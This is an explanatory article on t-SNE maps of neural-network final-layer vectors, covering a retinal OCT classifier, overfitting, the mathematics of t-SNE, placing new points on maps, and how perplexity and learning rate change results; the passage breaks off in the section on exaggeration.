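# t-SNE maps of a neural network's final-layer representations: class separation, overfitting and patient trajectories

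## Final-layer vectors, overfitting and the use of two-dimensional maps

A t-SNE map of a neural network's final-layer representations is a two-dimensional scatterplot in which each point stands for one input, such as a medical image. Points close together generally stand for inputs that the network represents in similar ways. Researchers use these maps to study classifiers, which are networks trained to sort inputs into categories. A classifier turns each input into hundreds or thousands of numbers, too many to plot, so researchers commonly reduce them to two with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008. Researchers often treat the maps as evidence about what the network has learned, whether it will work on new cases and, in medicine, how a disease develops.

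### From an image to a final-layer vector

In *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification*, Sherifi, Halili and Kasa-Halili (2026) trained a small network, ED126-A, to sort retinal scans into four classes. The scans are optical coherence tomography (OCT) images, which show the retina in cross-section. The classes are normal tissue; choroidal neovascularization (CNV), in which abnormal blood vessels grow beneath the retina; diabetic macular edema (DME), in which fluid collects in the retina's central area; and drusen, small deposits that can precede more serious disease.

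Each scan enters the network as a grid of 224 × 224 brightness values and passes through four blocks of hidden layers, the layers between input and output. Each block slides small filters across the grid, records how strongly each patch matches each filter, and halves the height and width of the result. The number of filters per layer rises from 32 in the first block to 256 in the fourth, which outputs 256 grids of 14 × 14 numbers. The network averages each grid, which leaves 256 numbers. One more hidden layer computes 256 new numbers from these, each a weighted sum plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. These outputs, or activations, are the scan's final-layer vector. Many papers call this last hidden layer the penultimate layer, because only the output layer follows it.

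The output layer is linear. For each class k it computes a score

zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

where h is the final-layer vector, wₖ is a list of 256 learned weights and bₖ is a learned constant. The softmax function then turns the four scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes the values sum to one. For example, scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. The output layer of ED126-A has only 1,028 of the network's roughly 1.24 million adjustable numbers. Chen (2024), in *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes*, describes this design as standard for classification, with a "base" network of any kind followed by a linear layer with softmax as the "prediction head".

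Because the head is so simple, the vector just before it is a natural one to inspect. The head scores class i above class j exactly when

(wᵢ − wⱼ) · h + (bᵢ − bⱼ) > 0

and the boundary between the two outcomes is flat. In two dimensions it would be a straight line; in 256 dimensions it is a hyperplane. Two sets of points are linearly separable if some hyperplane has all of one set on one side and all of the other set on the other side. The head cannot bend its boundaries around awkwardly placed points, so the earlier layers have to produce vectors that flat boundaries can divide.

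Training pushes the vectors that way. The usual measure of error for one example, cross-entropy, is −log p for the true class. A little calculus gives the direction in which a change in h would reduce this error fastest:

Σₖ (yₖ − pₖ) wₖ

Here yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The error falls when the vector moves towards the weights of the true class and away from the weights of each wrong class, in proportion to the probability that the wrong class currently receives. Training moves the vector only indirectly, by adjusting the weights of the earlier layers, which moves the vectors of many examples at once. Classes that overlap badly as raw pixels may therefore become linearly separable in the last hidden layer, though this is not guaranteed. Even if they do, the gap between them may be tiny, because linear separability only requires the classes to lie on opposite sides of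 a hyperplane.

### Training data, held-out data and overfitting

A network's performance on its training examples is a poor guide to its performance on new ones, so developers divide their labelled examples into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and the test set to measure final performance. The validation and test sets are both held-out data because developers never use them to adjust the weights directly. A separate test set is still necessary because the validation set influences the developers' choices.

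For ED126-A, Sherifi and colleagues used 76,515 training images, 21,861 validation images and 10,933 test images. They trained for 30 epochs, or passes through the training set, and kept the weights from the epoch with the lowest validation error. With those weights, accuracy was 97.66% on the training set, 96.11% on the validation set and 95.03% on the test set.

A network overfits when it fits its training examples in ways that do not carry over to held-out data, which shows up as a gap in performance between the two. The gap between training and test accuracy here is a modest 2.63 percentage points. A network that had memorised its training scans could score 100% on them and do little better than guess on the rest. The training record also shows a faint sign of overfitting, since in the two epochs after the chosen one, training accuracy rose to 97.78% while validation accuracy fell to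 95.41%. But validation accuracy had jumped by almost a full point in the epoch before, so a fall of that size may be noise.

Sherifi and colleagues split their data by image rather than by patient, so scans from one patient may appear in both the training set and the test set. They acknowledge that test accuracy may therefore overestimate how well the network would do on new patients. For the same reason, the measured gap between training and test results would understate overfitting.

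Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, took more care with this problem. Their collection included several photographs of the same lesion, and of similar lesions on the same person. They linked all images that appeared to be related and kept each linked group entirely within either the training or the validation data. Their test images came from separate collections and shared no lesions with the other two sets. These precautions matter for maps as well as accuracy figures. If test images have near-copies in the training set, a map of the test images may look similar to the training map even when the network would fail on new patients.

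### How researchers make a map

Dimensionality reduction replaces each long vector with a shorter one while preserving some chosen property of the data as far as possible. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a linear projection onto the directions along which the vectors vary most, so each coordinate on a PCA plot is a fixed weighted sum of the original numbers. t-SNE moves points around the plane until close neighbours among the vectors tend to be close neighbours on the map, and it has no fixed formula for converting a vector into coordinates.

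The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the trained network, so that its weights no longer change, and switch off any random alterations used only during training.
2. Run a chosen set of inputs through the network and store the final-layer vector of each one.
3. Give the stored vectors to t-SNE, without their labels, and obtain two coordinates per input.
4. Plot the points, and only then colour them by label.

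The labels on a t-SNE map might be the true class, the predicted class, the stage of a disease or the hospital that supplied the image. t-SNE never receives these labels, so it cannot use them to arrange the points. But if the map contains training examples, their labels helped to shape the vectors when the network was trained. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) includes such a map. It shows 500 training images from each of four classes (cats, dogs, cars and trucks), using vectors from a 64-number layer just before the softmax layer. The paper presents the map as intuitive support for an idea and cautions that t-SNE can introduce artefacts.

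Papers differ in how much of their t-SNE procedure they report. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) gives a full description. The researchers first used PCA to reduce each set of penultimate-layer activations to 50 numbers, a common step that reduces noise. They then ran t-SNE for 1,000 iterations with PCA-based starting positions, a fixed random seed and a perplexity of 30. Perplexity sets roughly how many neighbours t-SNE takes into account for each point.

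The layer named in a caption may not be the one that was mapped. Sherifi and colleagues describe their map as a projection of the penultimate layer, but they mapped the 256 averages from the pooling step, one layer earlier. The two layers are easy to confuse because both have 256 numbers. In many image networks, the pooled averages feed straight into the output layer, so they are the penultimate layer. ED126-A has another hidden layer between the pooling step and the output, so the argument about flat boundaries does not apply directly to the vectors on that map.

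### History and present use

In an early and prominent example, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained a network to play Atari video games. They applied t-SNE to its last hidden layer as it played Space Invaders, and coloured each game state by the future reward the network predicted rather than by class.

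Esteva and colleagues brought the method to a wide medical audience two years later. They took a network that others had trained on about 1.28 million everyday images and retrained it on photographs of skin disease. They then mapped its final-layer vectors, each containing 2,048 numbers, for 932 test images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. Melanomas gathered in the centre of the map and benign moles on the right. The colours marked four broad disease categories, although the network had trained on 757 finer ones. The map served as an illustration, while the paper's main claim, that the network matched dermatologists, rested on separate measurements of how often each correctly identified cancers and benign lesions.

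Other researchers used maps to find faults in networks. Utrecht University's *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, a web page about research that Rauber and colleagues published in 2017, describes a network that classified photographed digits. Each digit formed roughly two clusters on the map, one for bright digits on a dark background and one for the reverse. The page treats this distinction as useless and recommends removing it from the images beforehand. Rauber and colleagues also connected each example's positions across successive training epochs. These trails show the network changing while the example stays the same, unlike a trail that follows a changing patient through a fixed network.

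In medicine, a map can also show features that nobody labelled. A 2019 cancer-imaging paper, *Real-time intraoperative diagnosis by deep neural network driven multiphoton virtual histology*, describes a network that classified small tissue images only as cancer or normal, using a 512-number vector for each image. On a map of these vectors, collagen fibres, elastin fibres and vesicles still appeared in separate places.

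The practice is now routine enough to appear in introductory teaching. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) uses t-SNE to compare a trained and an untrained network on pictures of cats and automobiles, with each image represented by 16 numbers. Birchfield says an AI model wrote the book from online course notes that were also AI-written, so its topics probably reflect what such courses commonly cover.

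Three papers from 2026 use the maps in much the same way on quite different subjects. *Description-Guided CLIP Adaptation with Local Evidence Calibration for Few-Shot Plant Disease Recognition* compares two versions of a method using side-by-side maps of test images of diseased tomato, cassava and pear plants. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* applies t-SNE to the image-processing part of medical models that handle both pictures and text, and reports a numerical score for class separation beside each map. *MedJev*, also about a medical model of pictures and text, maps each of four benchmarks separately so that the data from one cannot affect the arrangement of another. The last two papers map internal representations other than the final-layer vector of an ordinary classifier, but they draw conclusions from the maps in a similar way.

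Researchers draw three main conclusions from such maps. The most common is that the network has learned to distinguish the classes whose colours separate. Khan, Waqar and colleagues (2026), in *MS-SSE-Net*, drew this conclusion about a network that sorts photographs of cracks by surface type. They linked the well-isolated clusters to the classes with perfect test scores, and the overlap between decks and walls to the few images the network confused. One isolated class was cob, a building material made of earth and straw. Its 5,000 images all derive from just 100 distinct surfaces, so the cluster may be tight partly because it contains altered copies of the same pictures.

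A second use is to diagnose overfitting, usually by comparing a map of training data with a map of held-out data. In a review of earlier visualization work, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, already listed the identification of underfitting and overfitting models among the benefits of two-dimensional projections. (An underfitting model performs poorly even on its training data.)

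The third conclusion is that readers can easily mistake a stage order for a patient path, or see either where neither exists. A stage order arranges different patients, each seen once, by severity of disease. A patient path is the sequence of points that one patient produces over repeated measurements. On the map of ED126-A, the CNV clusters interlock with the edge of the drusen cluster. Drusen can be an early sign of progressive retinal disease, but the map does not follow any eye over time, so the contact between the clusters does not show one condition developing into the other. Sherifi and colleagues conclude from this contact that the network confuses the two groups. It labelled 176 of the 3,746 CNV test scans as drusen.

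## How t-SNE computes a map

t-SNE converts the distances between final-layer vectors into probabilities that express how near each pair is. It then searches for positions on the plane that produce similar probabilities. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, adapted it from stochastic neighbour embedding (SNE), a method that Hinton and Sam Roweis had published in 2002. The formulas are short, and they largely settle which features of a finished map carry information about the vectors.

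### Affinities between vectors

Let hᵢ be the final-layer vector of input i, and let ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖ be the straight-line distance between two such vectors. For each point i, t-SNE gives every other point j a conditional affinity:

pⱼ|ᵢ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖hᵢ − hₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over all points k other than i. The numerator is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on point i, so it is close to 1 for very near points and falls with distance at a rate set by the bandwidth σᵢ. Dividing by the sum makes the affinities from point i add up to one, so they can be read as the probabilities of picking each other point as a neighbour of i, with nearer points more likely to be picked.

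Suppose a point has only three others around it, at distances 1, 2 and 3. With a bandwidth of 1, the Gaussian weights are about 0.61, 0.14 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum gives affinities of about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. With a bandwidth of 2, the curve is wider and the affinities are more even, at about 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18.

Users do not choose bandwidths directly. They choose one perplexity for the whole map, and t-SNE finds the bandwidth that gives each point that perplexity. The definition is

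perplexity = 2ᴴ, where H = −Σⱼ pⱼ|ᵢ log₂ pⱼ|ᵢ

H is the Shannon entropy, which measures in bits how evenly the probability is spread. If k neighbours had an affinity of 1/k each and all other points had none, the perplexity would be exactly k. Perplexity is therefore an effective number of neighbours, though it need not be a whole number and no sharp cut-off separates neighbours from other points. In the example, it is about 1.7 with a bandwidth of 1 and about 2.8 with a bandwidth of 2. It cannot exceed 3 because there are only three neighbours.

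A wider bandwidth always gives a higher perplexity, so t-SNE can find the bandwidth that gives the requested perplexity by repeatedly halving an interval. If the user asks for a perplexity of 2, the bandwidth here must lie between 1 and 2. The midpoint, 1.5, gives a perplexity of about 2.5, which is too high. A bandwidth of 1.25 gives about 2.2, still too high, and 1.125 gives slightly less than 2. The search converges on about 1.16. Real maps contain hundreds or thousands of points, and van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as the typical range for perplexity.

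The conditional affinities are lopsided. An isolated point has to distribute a full unit of probability among the others, even if each of them has many closer neighbours and gives it almost nothing in return. t-SNE therefore combines the two directions into one affinity per pair:

pᵢⱼ = (pⱼ|ᵢ + pᵢ|ⱼ) / 2n

Here n is the number of points, and dividing by 2n makes the affinities of all pairs sum to one. Van der Maaten and Hinton rejected a more obvious definition, which uses a single Gaussian bandwidth for all pairs, because an outlier would then have a tiny affinity with every other point, and its map position would hardly affect the result. With the combined definition, each point's affinities add up to more than 1/(2n), so every point has a real influence on the map.

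### The crowding problem and the heavy-tailed curve

On the map, each input i has a position yᵢ, which is a pair of coordinates. t-SNE first gives each pair of positions a weight,

tᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

and then divides by the sum of the weights over all pairs to get the map affinity:

qᵢⱼ = tᵢⱼ / Σₖ≠ₗ tₖₗ

The weight follows Student's t distribution with one degree of freedom, the "t" in t-SNE. This curve has a heavy tail, meaning it falls much more slowly than a Gaussian at long distances. Every point in the map uses the same curve, with no bandwidth to adjust.

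SNE used a Gaussian on the map as well, and its maps suffered from what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. A plane has too little room for the neighbourhoods of a high-dimensional space. For example, 11 points can all be the same distance from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can on a plane. Volume also grows much faster with distance in ten dimensions. If points fill a ten-dimensional ball evenly, only about one in a thousand lies within half the radius of the centre, compared with one in four for a flat disc. A map that shows the nearest points at the right distances therefore has too little space for the moderately distant ones and places them much too far away. In SNE, each of these points exerts a slight pull towards the centre, and there are so many of them that together they crush the map and close the gaps between natural groups.

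The heavy tail removes most of this pull by changing the map distance that reproduces a given Gaussian weight. The table shows this distance for each of the three neighbours in the example, using a bandwidth of 1 and ignoring the division by the sum.

| Distance between vectors | Gaussian weight | Map distance, Gaussian curve | Map distance, Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
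| 2 | 0.14 | 1.41 | 2.53 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 2.12 | 9.43 |

The Gaussian curve keeps the proportions of 1 to 2 to 3. Student's t leaves the nearest neighbour in about the same place but puts the third more than four times as far out. Moderately distant points can therefore sit far away without being pulled back, which lets gaps open between groups. However, map distances are no longer proportional to the original ones, even in this small example, and the white space around a group is partly a product of the Student's t curve.

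### The objective and its two forces

t-SNE measures the mismatch between the two sets of affinities with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is its objective, the quantity it tries to make as small as possible:

C = Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

C is zero if every q equals the corresponding p, and positive otherwise. A perfect match is rarely possible in two dimensions, so the map depends on which errors increase C most.

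Imagine a map with a perfect match. Now change a single pair so that its share of the total weight goes from p to r, and rescale all the shares so that they sum to one again. With natural logarithms, the cost rises from zero to

p log(p / r) + log(1 − p + r)

Two true neighbours might have an affinity of 0.001, and two dissimilar points an affinity of 0.00001. Moving the neighbours apart until their map affinity falls to 0.00001 adds a penalty of about 0.0036. Moving the dissimilar points together until their map affinity rises to 0.001 adds about 0.0009, roughly a quarter as much. This smaller penalty arises because map affinities must sum to one, so any share given to dissimilar points leaves less for neighbours. As the lower affinity approaches zero, the penalty for separating the neighbours grows without limit, while the penalty for giving any dissimilar pair a share of 0.001 never exceeds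 about 0.001. The calculation is simplified, since moving a point on a real map changes its distance to every other point. But the asymmetry is general, so two points lying side by side on a map are weaker evidence of similarity than one might expect.

The objective can also be written, up to a constant, as a sum of two parts:

C = constant − Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ log tᵢⱼ + log Σₖ≠ₗ tₖₗ

The first part falls when points with a high affinity move closer together. The second falls when points of any kind move apart. Differentiating with respect to the position of point i gives the gradient, which has one sum for each part:

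∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ pᵢⱼ tᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ) − 4 Σⱼ qᵢⱼ tᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ)

t-SNE moves each point against its gradient. The first sum then acts as an attraction towards every other point, in proportion to their affinity as vectors. The second acts as a repulsion, which is strongest between points that are already close on the map. The two forces between a pair cancel when p equals q. If the pair is too far apart for its affinity, attraction wins; if it is too close, repulsion wins. So although a single pair of misplaced strangers costs little, a group of strangers in the wrong place meets a push from every point around it.

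The original vectors affect only the attraction between points. The repulsion depends only on the points' current positions on the map, so it is the same for two non-neighbors whether their vectors are fairly different or extremely different.

### Moving the points

The original algorithm starts with all points in a tiny random cloud around the centre of the map. At each iteration it calculates the gradient and moves every point:

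new yᵢ = yᵢ − η ∂C/∂yᵢ + α (yᵢ − previous yᵢ)

The t-SNE learning rate, η, sets the step size. The last term is momentum, which carries part of the previous movement into the next one. Van der Maaten and Hinton ran 1,000 iterations, with α at 0.5 for the first 250 and 0.8 after that. They started η at 100, and an automatic rule then adjusted it.

They also added a first phase, early exaggeration, that multiplies every pᵢⱼ by 4 for 50 iterations. This multiplies the attraction by 4 and leaves the formula for the repulsion unchanged. Neighbours quickly contract into tight groups with a lot of empty space between them, so the groups can move past one another into a better overall arrangement. When the phase ends, the attraction returns to normal and the groups expand. Van der Maaten's widely used 2014 version raised the factor to 12 and the length to 250 iterations.

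Much of the grouping visible in a map may form during the exaggeration phase. In *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) ran t-SNE on 10,000 images of the handwritten digits 0 to 5, using a much larger exaggeration factor derived from theory. The groups had essentially formed by the end of the exaggeration phase, and the rest of the run rearranged them.

t-SNE stops at an arrangement of points that small movements cannot improve. This may not be the best possible arrangement, and different settings or starting positions can produce different maps.

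Calculating every force directly takes time proportional to the square of the number of points, which van der Maaten and Hinton considered infeasible for many more than 10,000 points. Current software approximates the forces instead. Poličar, Stražar and Zupan (2024) describe *openTSNE*, a program library that can map millions of points in minutes. It calculates attraction only between each point and a limited number of its nearest neighbours, sets the attraction between all other pairs to zero, and approximates the repulsion.

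### What the map keeps and what it loses

The t-SNE objective favours keeping near neighbours close together, and the original experiments suggest that it does this well. Van der Maaten and Hinton mapped 6,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, using a variant of t-SNE that calculated the affinities from all 60,000 images. They then classified each digit by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. The error rate was 5.75% with the original 784 pixel values and 5.13% with the two map coordinates, so the map lost nothing needed for this task and removed a little noise.

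t-SNE retains little information about the distances between well-separated groups. With a bandwidth of 1, a point at distance 5 has a Gaussian weight of about 0.000004, and a point at distance 10 has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻²². Both are practically zero compared with the weights of near neighbours. Groups therefore attract each other with practically no force whether they are 5 or 10 units apart, and the repulsion does not depend on the original distance. Faint remaining affinities and the starting positions largely determine which groups end up next to each other. At long range the t curve approaches an inverse-square law, so the ratios between the map affinities of distant groups also barely change when the whole layout expands or shrinks.

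The search for bandwidths removes differences in density. If the three neighbours in the example were at distances 10, 20 and 30, the bandwidth for a perplexity of 2 would be about 11.6 instead of 1.16, and the affinities would be identical. Similarly, if two well-separated groups have the same number of points and the same internal pattern, but one is ten times as wide as the other, the affinities within the two groups match, so the objective does not favour drawing either one larger. A compact patch of colour on a map of final-layer vectors is therefore not evidence that the network represents that class more uniformly than the others. Van der Maaten and Hinton noted that in SNE even two-dimensional data would not be a perfect map of themselves, because the bandwidth varies among the vectors but not on the map.

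t-SNE hides the isolation of outliers in much the same way. However far a vector is from the others, its affinities with them add up to more than 1/(2n), and this attraction keeps it near them in the map. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that no t-SNE map can show one point as extremely far from all the others. They also prove that adding a constant to every squared distance between input vectors leaves the map unchanged.

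Unlike the axes of a PCA plot, the axes of a t-SNE map have no meaning. The objective depends only on the distances between map points, so rotating, shifting or mirroring the whole map leaves the objective unchanged. If a disease appears to progress from left to right on one map, an equally good map could show it progressing from top to bottom.

Two or three dimensions cannot fully represent data that vary in many independent ways, whichever method makes the map. Van der Maaten and Hinton make this point and cite an estimate that images of faces vary in about 100 such ways. As a partial remedy, they suggested first simplifying the data with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it, and then applying t-SNE to the compressed data. Maps of final-layer vectors are also made from data that a network has simplified, but that network is a classifier,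 which learns from labels which variation to keep.

### Placing new points on an existing map

t-SNE does not produce a formula for converting a vector into map coordinates, so it cannot add the vector of a new patient's scan to an existing map. Rerunning t-SNE with the new vector included may move all the old points, which makes the two maps hard to compare.

*Learning a Parametric Embedding by Preserving Local Structure* (van der Maaten, 2009) introduced one solution, parametric t-SNE, which trains a second neural network to turn each vector into two coordinates. Training adjusts this network's weights to reduce the t-SNE objective, instead of moving the points freely. The trained network can then compute a position for any new vector.

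The denominator of q sums over every pair of points, so calculating it would require passing the whole dataset through the network before each small adjustment, which would be too slow. The 2009 method instead works on large batches, for example of 5,000 points, and calculates affinities separately within each one. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) notes that the method therefore does not explicitly preserve relations between points in different batches.

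Newer parametric versions approximate the objective in other ways, and researchers disagree about how good they are. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) describes parametric and ordinary maps of MNIST as qualitatively similar. In *Navigating the Effect of Parametrization for Dimensionality Reduction*, Huang, Wang and Rudin (2024) examined the same digits and found that the parametric maps kept the overall arrangement but blurred the boundaries between groups. They measured distances among images of 3s and 8s and found that random pairs were closer together, relative to nearest neighbours, in the parametric maps than in the ordinary ones. They attribute this to insufficient repulsion between points that are not neighbours, and making the network deeper than three hidden layers helped little. Their measurements are more convincing than a visual comparison, and they matter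 for maps of classifiers because a blurred boundary on a parametric map could come from the mapping network even when the classes are well separated in the final-layer vectors.

The alternative is to keep the old map fixed and look for the best position for each new point. Poličar and colleagues describe a version of this. For a new vector h′ with an unknown position y′, they calculate its affinity with every point i on the existing map:

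pᵢ = exp(−‖hᵢ − h′‖² / 2σ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖hₖ − h′‖² / 2σ²)

qᵢ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − y′‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ (1 + ‖yₖ − y′‖²)⁻¹

They then adjust only y′ to reduce the mismatch between p and q. They do not average the affinities in the two directions, because the old points keep the affinities they had. The old points also cannot move to make room, so a new point that belongs in the middle of a group may meet too much repulsion to settle there. To compensate, Poličar and colleagues multiply the attraction by 1.5, and they use a very small t-SNE learning rate of about 0.1 to keep the movement stable. They tested the method by placing 27,499 mouse retinal cells from one experiment on a map of 44,808 retinal cells from another. The new cells landed on the groups of the corresponding cell types.

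*SemCSE-Multi* (2025), which maps scientific texts, uses a close variant that keeps the two-way averaging. It starts each new point at the mean map position of its five nearest neighbours among the original vectors.

A fixed map can also hold far more data than t-SNE could handle in one run. *Mapping the stereotyped behaviour of freely-moving fruit flies* (2013) had about 360,000 data points for each of 59 flies. The researchers built a map from 35,000 selected points and placed others on it individually. They also placed data from female flies on a map built from males, and the median loss after placement was only 1% higher for the females.

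Some methods combine a learned rule with a search for the best position. *FloDR* (2026), which is not a form of t-SNE, first sends a new vector through a trained network. This step preserves the general ranking of distances but few of the vector's neighbours, because training constrained the map only at the training points. An optional second step restores the neighbours by pulling the new point towards its 15 nearest training points while the rest of the map stays fixed.

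New vectors that resemble nothing on the existing map are harder to place. In the formulas above, a new point's affinities sum to one however far away it is. If its nearest old vectors are at distances of 100, 200 and 300, the bandwidth search gives them the same affinities as if they were at 1, 2 and 3, and the new point lands in the same place. A scan of a disease that is not on the map could therefore appear in the middle of a familiar group. The leftover cost would not reveal the error, because it depends on the same affinities. New points also exert no force on one another in this scheme, so a hundred scans of the unfamiliar disease would not push the old points aside to form their own region.

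Boytsov, Fouquet and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Exploring Dynamic High-Dimensional Datasets with LION-tSNE*, compared many ways of placing new points and found that no existing method handled both ordinary points and outliers well. Their own method, LION-tSNE, first checks how far the new vector is from the old ones in the original space. If at least two old vectors lie within a chosen radius, it places the new one at a weighted average of their map positions, with nearer ones counting more. If none do, it treats the new vector as an outlier and puts it in an empty part of the map. If only one does, it places the new vector with that neighbour only if the neighbour is itself an outlier. An outlier's position within the empty space is arbitrary, so a reader can tell that the vector is unlike the others but not which of them it resembles most.

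## How perplexity, learning rate, starting positions and random seed change the map

Perplexity changes the affinities that a t-SNE map has to match. The t-SNE learning rate, early exaggeration, the number of iterations and the starting positions affect only the search for an arrangement that matches them well.

Some of the resulting differences, such as a rotation of the map, don't affect the conclusions. Separate groups can also swap places harmlessly, provided nobody draws conclusions from which groups are next to each other. The conclusions do change when a group appears on one map but not another, two groups merge, or one group splits.

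### Perplexity

At a very low perplexity only a handful of neighbours attract each point, and small accidental clumps in the data can turn into islands.

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, showed the effect of perplexity using small artificial datasets whose structure they knew. One dataset had 500 points drawn at random from a round Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions, so it contained no meaningful groups. At a perplexity of 2, the map still seemed to show distinct clusters. At 30, the points were spread out almost evenly. This represents the cloud fairly, because its points lie close to the surface of a sphere with roughly equal spaces between them. A researcher who tuned the perplexity to bring out structure would have chosen the misleading map.

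Very high perplexities can merge separate clusters. When Wattenberg and colleagues mapped two widely separated clusters, both appeared at perplexities from 5 to 50, although their shapes varied a lot. At 100, they merged. Perplexity has to be smaller than the number of points, or the software can behave unpredictably.

Shapes on the map can change with perplexity even within its usual range. In another test, a compact group sat inside a group 50 times as spread out. At a perplexity of 30, the map correctly showed the small group surrounded by the large one. At 50, the outer group became a ring, which a reader could easily mistake for a one-dimensional structure. On a map of patients, someone might take a similar curve for the course of a disease.

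The best perplexity also depends on the number of points. Wattenberg and colleagues placed three clusters of 50 points each so that one pair was five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed the spacing well, while lower values made the clusters look equally far apart. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried showed the spacing well.

openTSNE's *Parameter guide* explains why. A perplexity of 30 covers nearly a third of a dataset of 100 points, but only a tiny part of one with 10,000, for which the guide suggests a value such as 500 to show the overall structure. The cost is some local detail and a longer run. In the guide's example, raising perplexity from 30 to 500 increased the computing time from about one and a half minutes to six.

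Kobak and Berens (2019), who studied maps of gene activity in single cells, combine the standard perplexity of 30 with a larger one, 1% of the sample size, when that is much higher than 30. For 2,000 points, 1% is only 20, so they would use 30 alone. For 200,000 points, it is 2,000, which takes too long to compute. For datasets of that size, they first map a random subset, place the remaining points near their neighbours on that map, and use the result as the starting positions for a full run at an ordinary perplexity.

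*Convergence analysis of t-SNE as a gradient flow* (2024) notes that the usual perplexity range of 5 to 50 has no known theoretical basis. In *Large data limits and scaling laws for tSNE*, Murray and Pickarski (2024) examined what happens as the number of points, n, grows. If perplexity stays fixed, each point's nearest neighbours get closer and the bandwidths shrink, in proportion to n^(−1/d) for data in d dimensions. Their analysis covers perplexities that grow faster than log n but slower than n. Even then, the bandwidths shrink towards zero and the attraction fades, so repulsion dominates and the best map keeps expanding instead of stabilising. They proved this for an averaged version of the objective and suspect that it also holds for the original.

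This result concerns a limit that no real dataset reaches, and it does not identify a correct perplexity. But it is a reason for caution when comparing maps with very different numbers of points, such as those of a large training set and a small test set, because using the same perplexity for both does not make them equivalent.

### The t-SNE learning rate

If the learning rate is too low, early exaggeration may end before all the members of a group have come together. The group can then settle into several clusters with other points between them, and the reader sees several groups where the vectors form only one.

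Belkina, Ciccolella and colleagues (2019), in *Automated optimized parameters for T-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding*, found this problem in cytometry data, which record the proteins in or on individual cells. They mapped two datasets of a million cells each, using the settings then common in cytometry software: 1,000 iterations, the first 250 with exaggeration, and a learning rate of 200. Known cell types overlapped heavily or broke into random fragments. They examined fragments of the same type from a similar run and found no pattern in the proteins that explained the split. On a map of patients, a reader could mistake fragments like these for subtypes of a disease.

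Belkina and colleagues then varied the step size. Each run began with a plateau, during which the mismatch between the two sets of affinities barely fell. At a rate of 25 or 50, the plateau had not ended after 1,000 exaggerated iterations. At 200 it took about 700, almost three times as long as the standard exaggeration phase. Results kept improving up to a rate of about 64,000, but at about 256,000 the steps were so large that the search became ineffective. The most efficient rates were close to the number of points divided by 12, the exaggeration factor. They therefore recommended

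η = n / α

where α is now the exaggeration factor, not the momentum.

The gradient formula shows why this rule makes sense. The affinities of all pairs sum to one, so those of a single point sum to about 1/n. In the tiny starting cloud, all the map weights tᵢⱼ are close to 1. If the constant 4 in the gradient is absorbed into η, and momentum and repulsion are ignored, each exaggerated step therefore moves a point by about

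αη / n

of the way to the weighted average position of its neighbours. With η = n/α, it moves the whole way. A much larger rate makes it overshoot. This agrees with a result by Linderman and Steinerberger that, with a fixed step size, t-SNE will generally not converge if αη is greater than n.

Suppose a network monitors hospital patients and produces one final-layer vector per patient per hour. The table compares the rule with the old fixed default of 200 for a small and a large collection of these patient-hours. According to the *TSNE* documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, a learning rate of 200 in scikit-learn equals 800 in most other libraries. Scikit-learn's automatic setting is n/12/4, with a minimum of 50. All rates in the table, including scikit-learn's, use the other libraries' scale.

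| Setting | 2,000 patient-hours | 200,000 patient-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, n/12 | 167 | 16,667 |
| scikit-learn's automatic rate | 200 | 16,667 |
| Old default of 200 in other libraries | 200 | 200 |
| scikit-learn's old default of 200 | 800 | 800 |

For 2,000 patient-hours, the old default learning rate of 200 is close to the recommended value. For 200,000, it is about 83 times too small, and each exaggerated step moves a point only about 1.2% of the way to the average position of its neighbours. Pulling a large group together takes many such steps, because each point is attracted mainly to its nearest neighbours, not the whole group. Momentum and automatic adjustment of the step size help, but not enough in the experiments with a million cells.

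According to scikit-learn, a learning rate that is too low may squeeze most points into a dense cloud with a few outliers, and one that is too high may produce a ball in which every point is about equally far from its nearest neighbours. Once the rate is high enough, its exact value often matters little. *Impact of model parameter degeneracy on leptonic radiation models* (2025), which studies the light from a type of active galaxy, found that at a perplexity of 30 the points were poorly separated at a rate of 10, while the maps at 300 and 700 looked almost the same.

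### Exaggeration and the number of iterations

Belkina and colleagues also tested different exaggeration factors in t-SNE. Without exaggeration, groups remained fragmented even after 3,000 iterations. Factors between 4 and 20 gave similar maps, so the usual choice of 12 is not critical. A factor of 200 distorted the map and lost some of the smaller cell populations.

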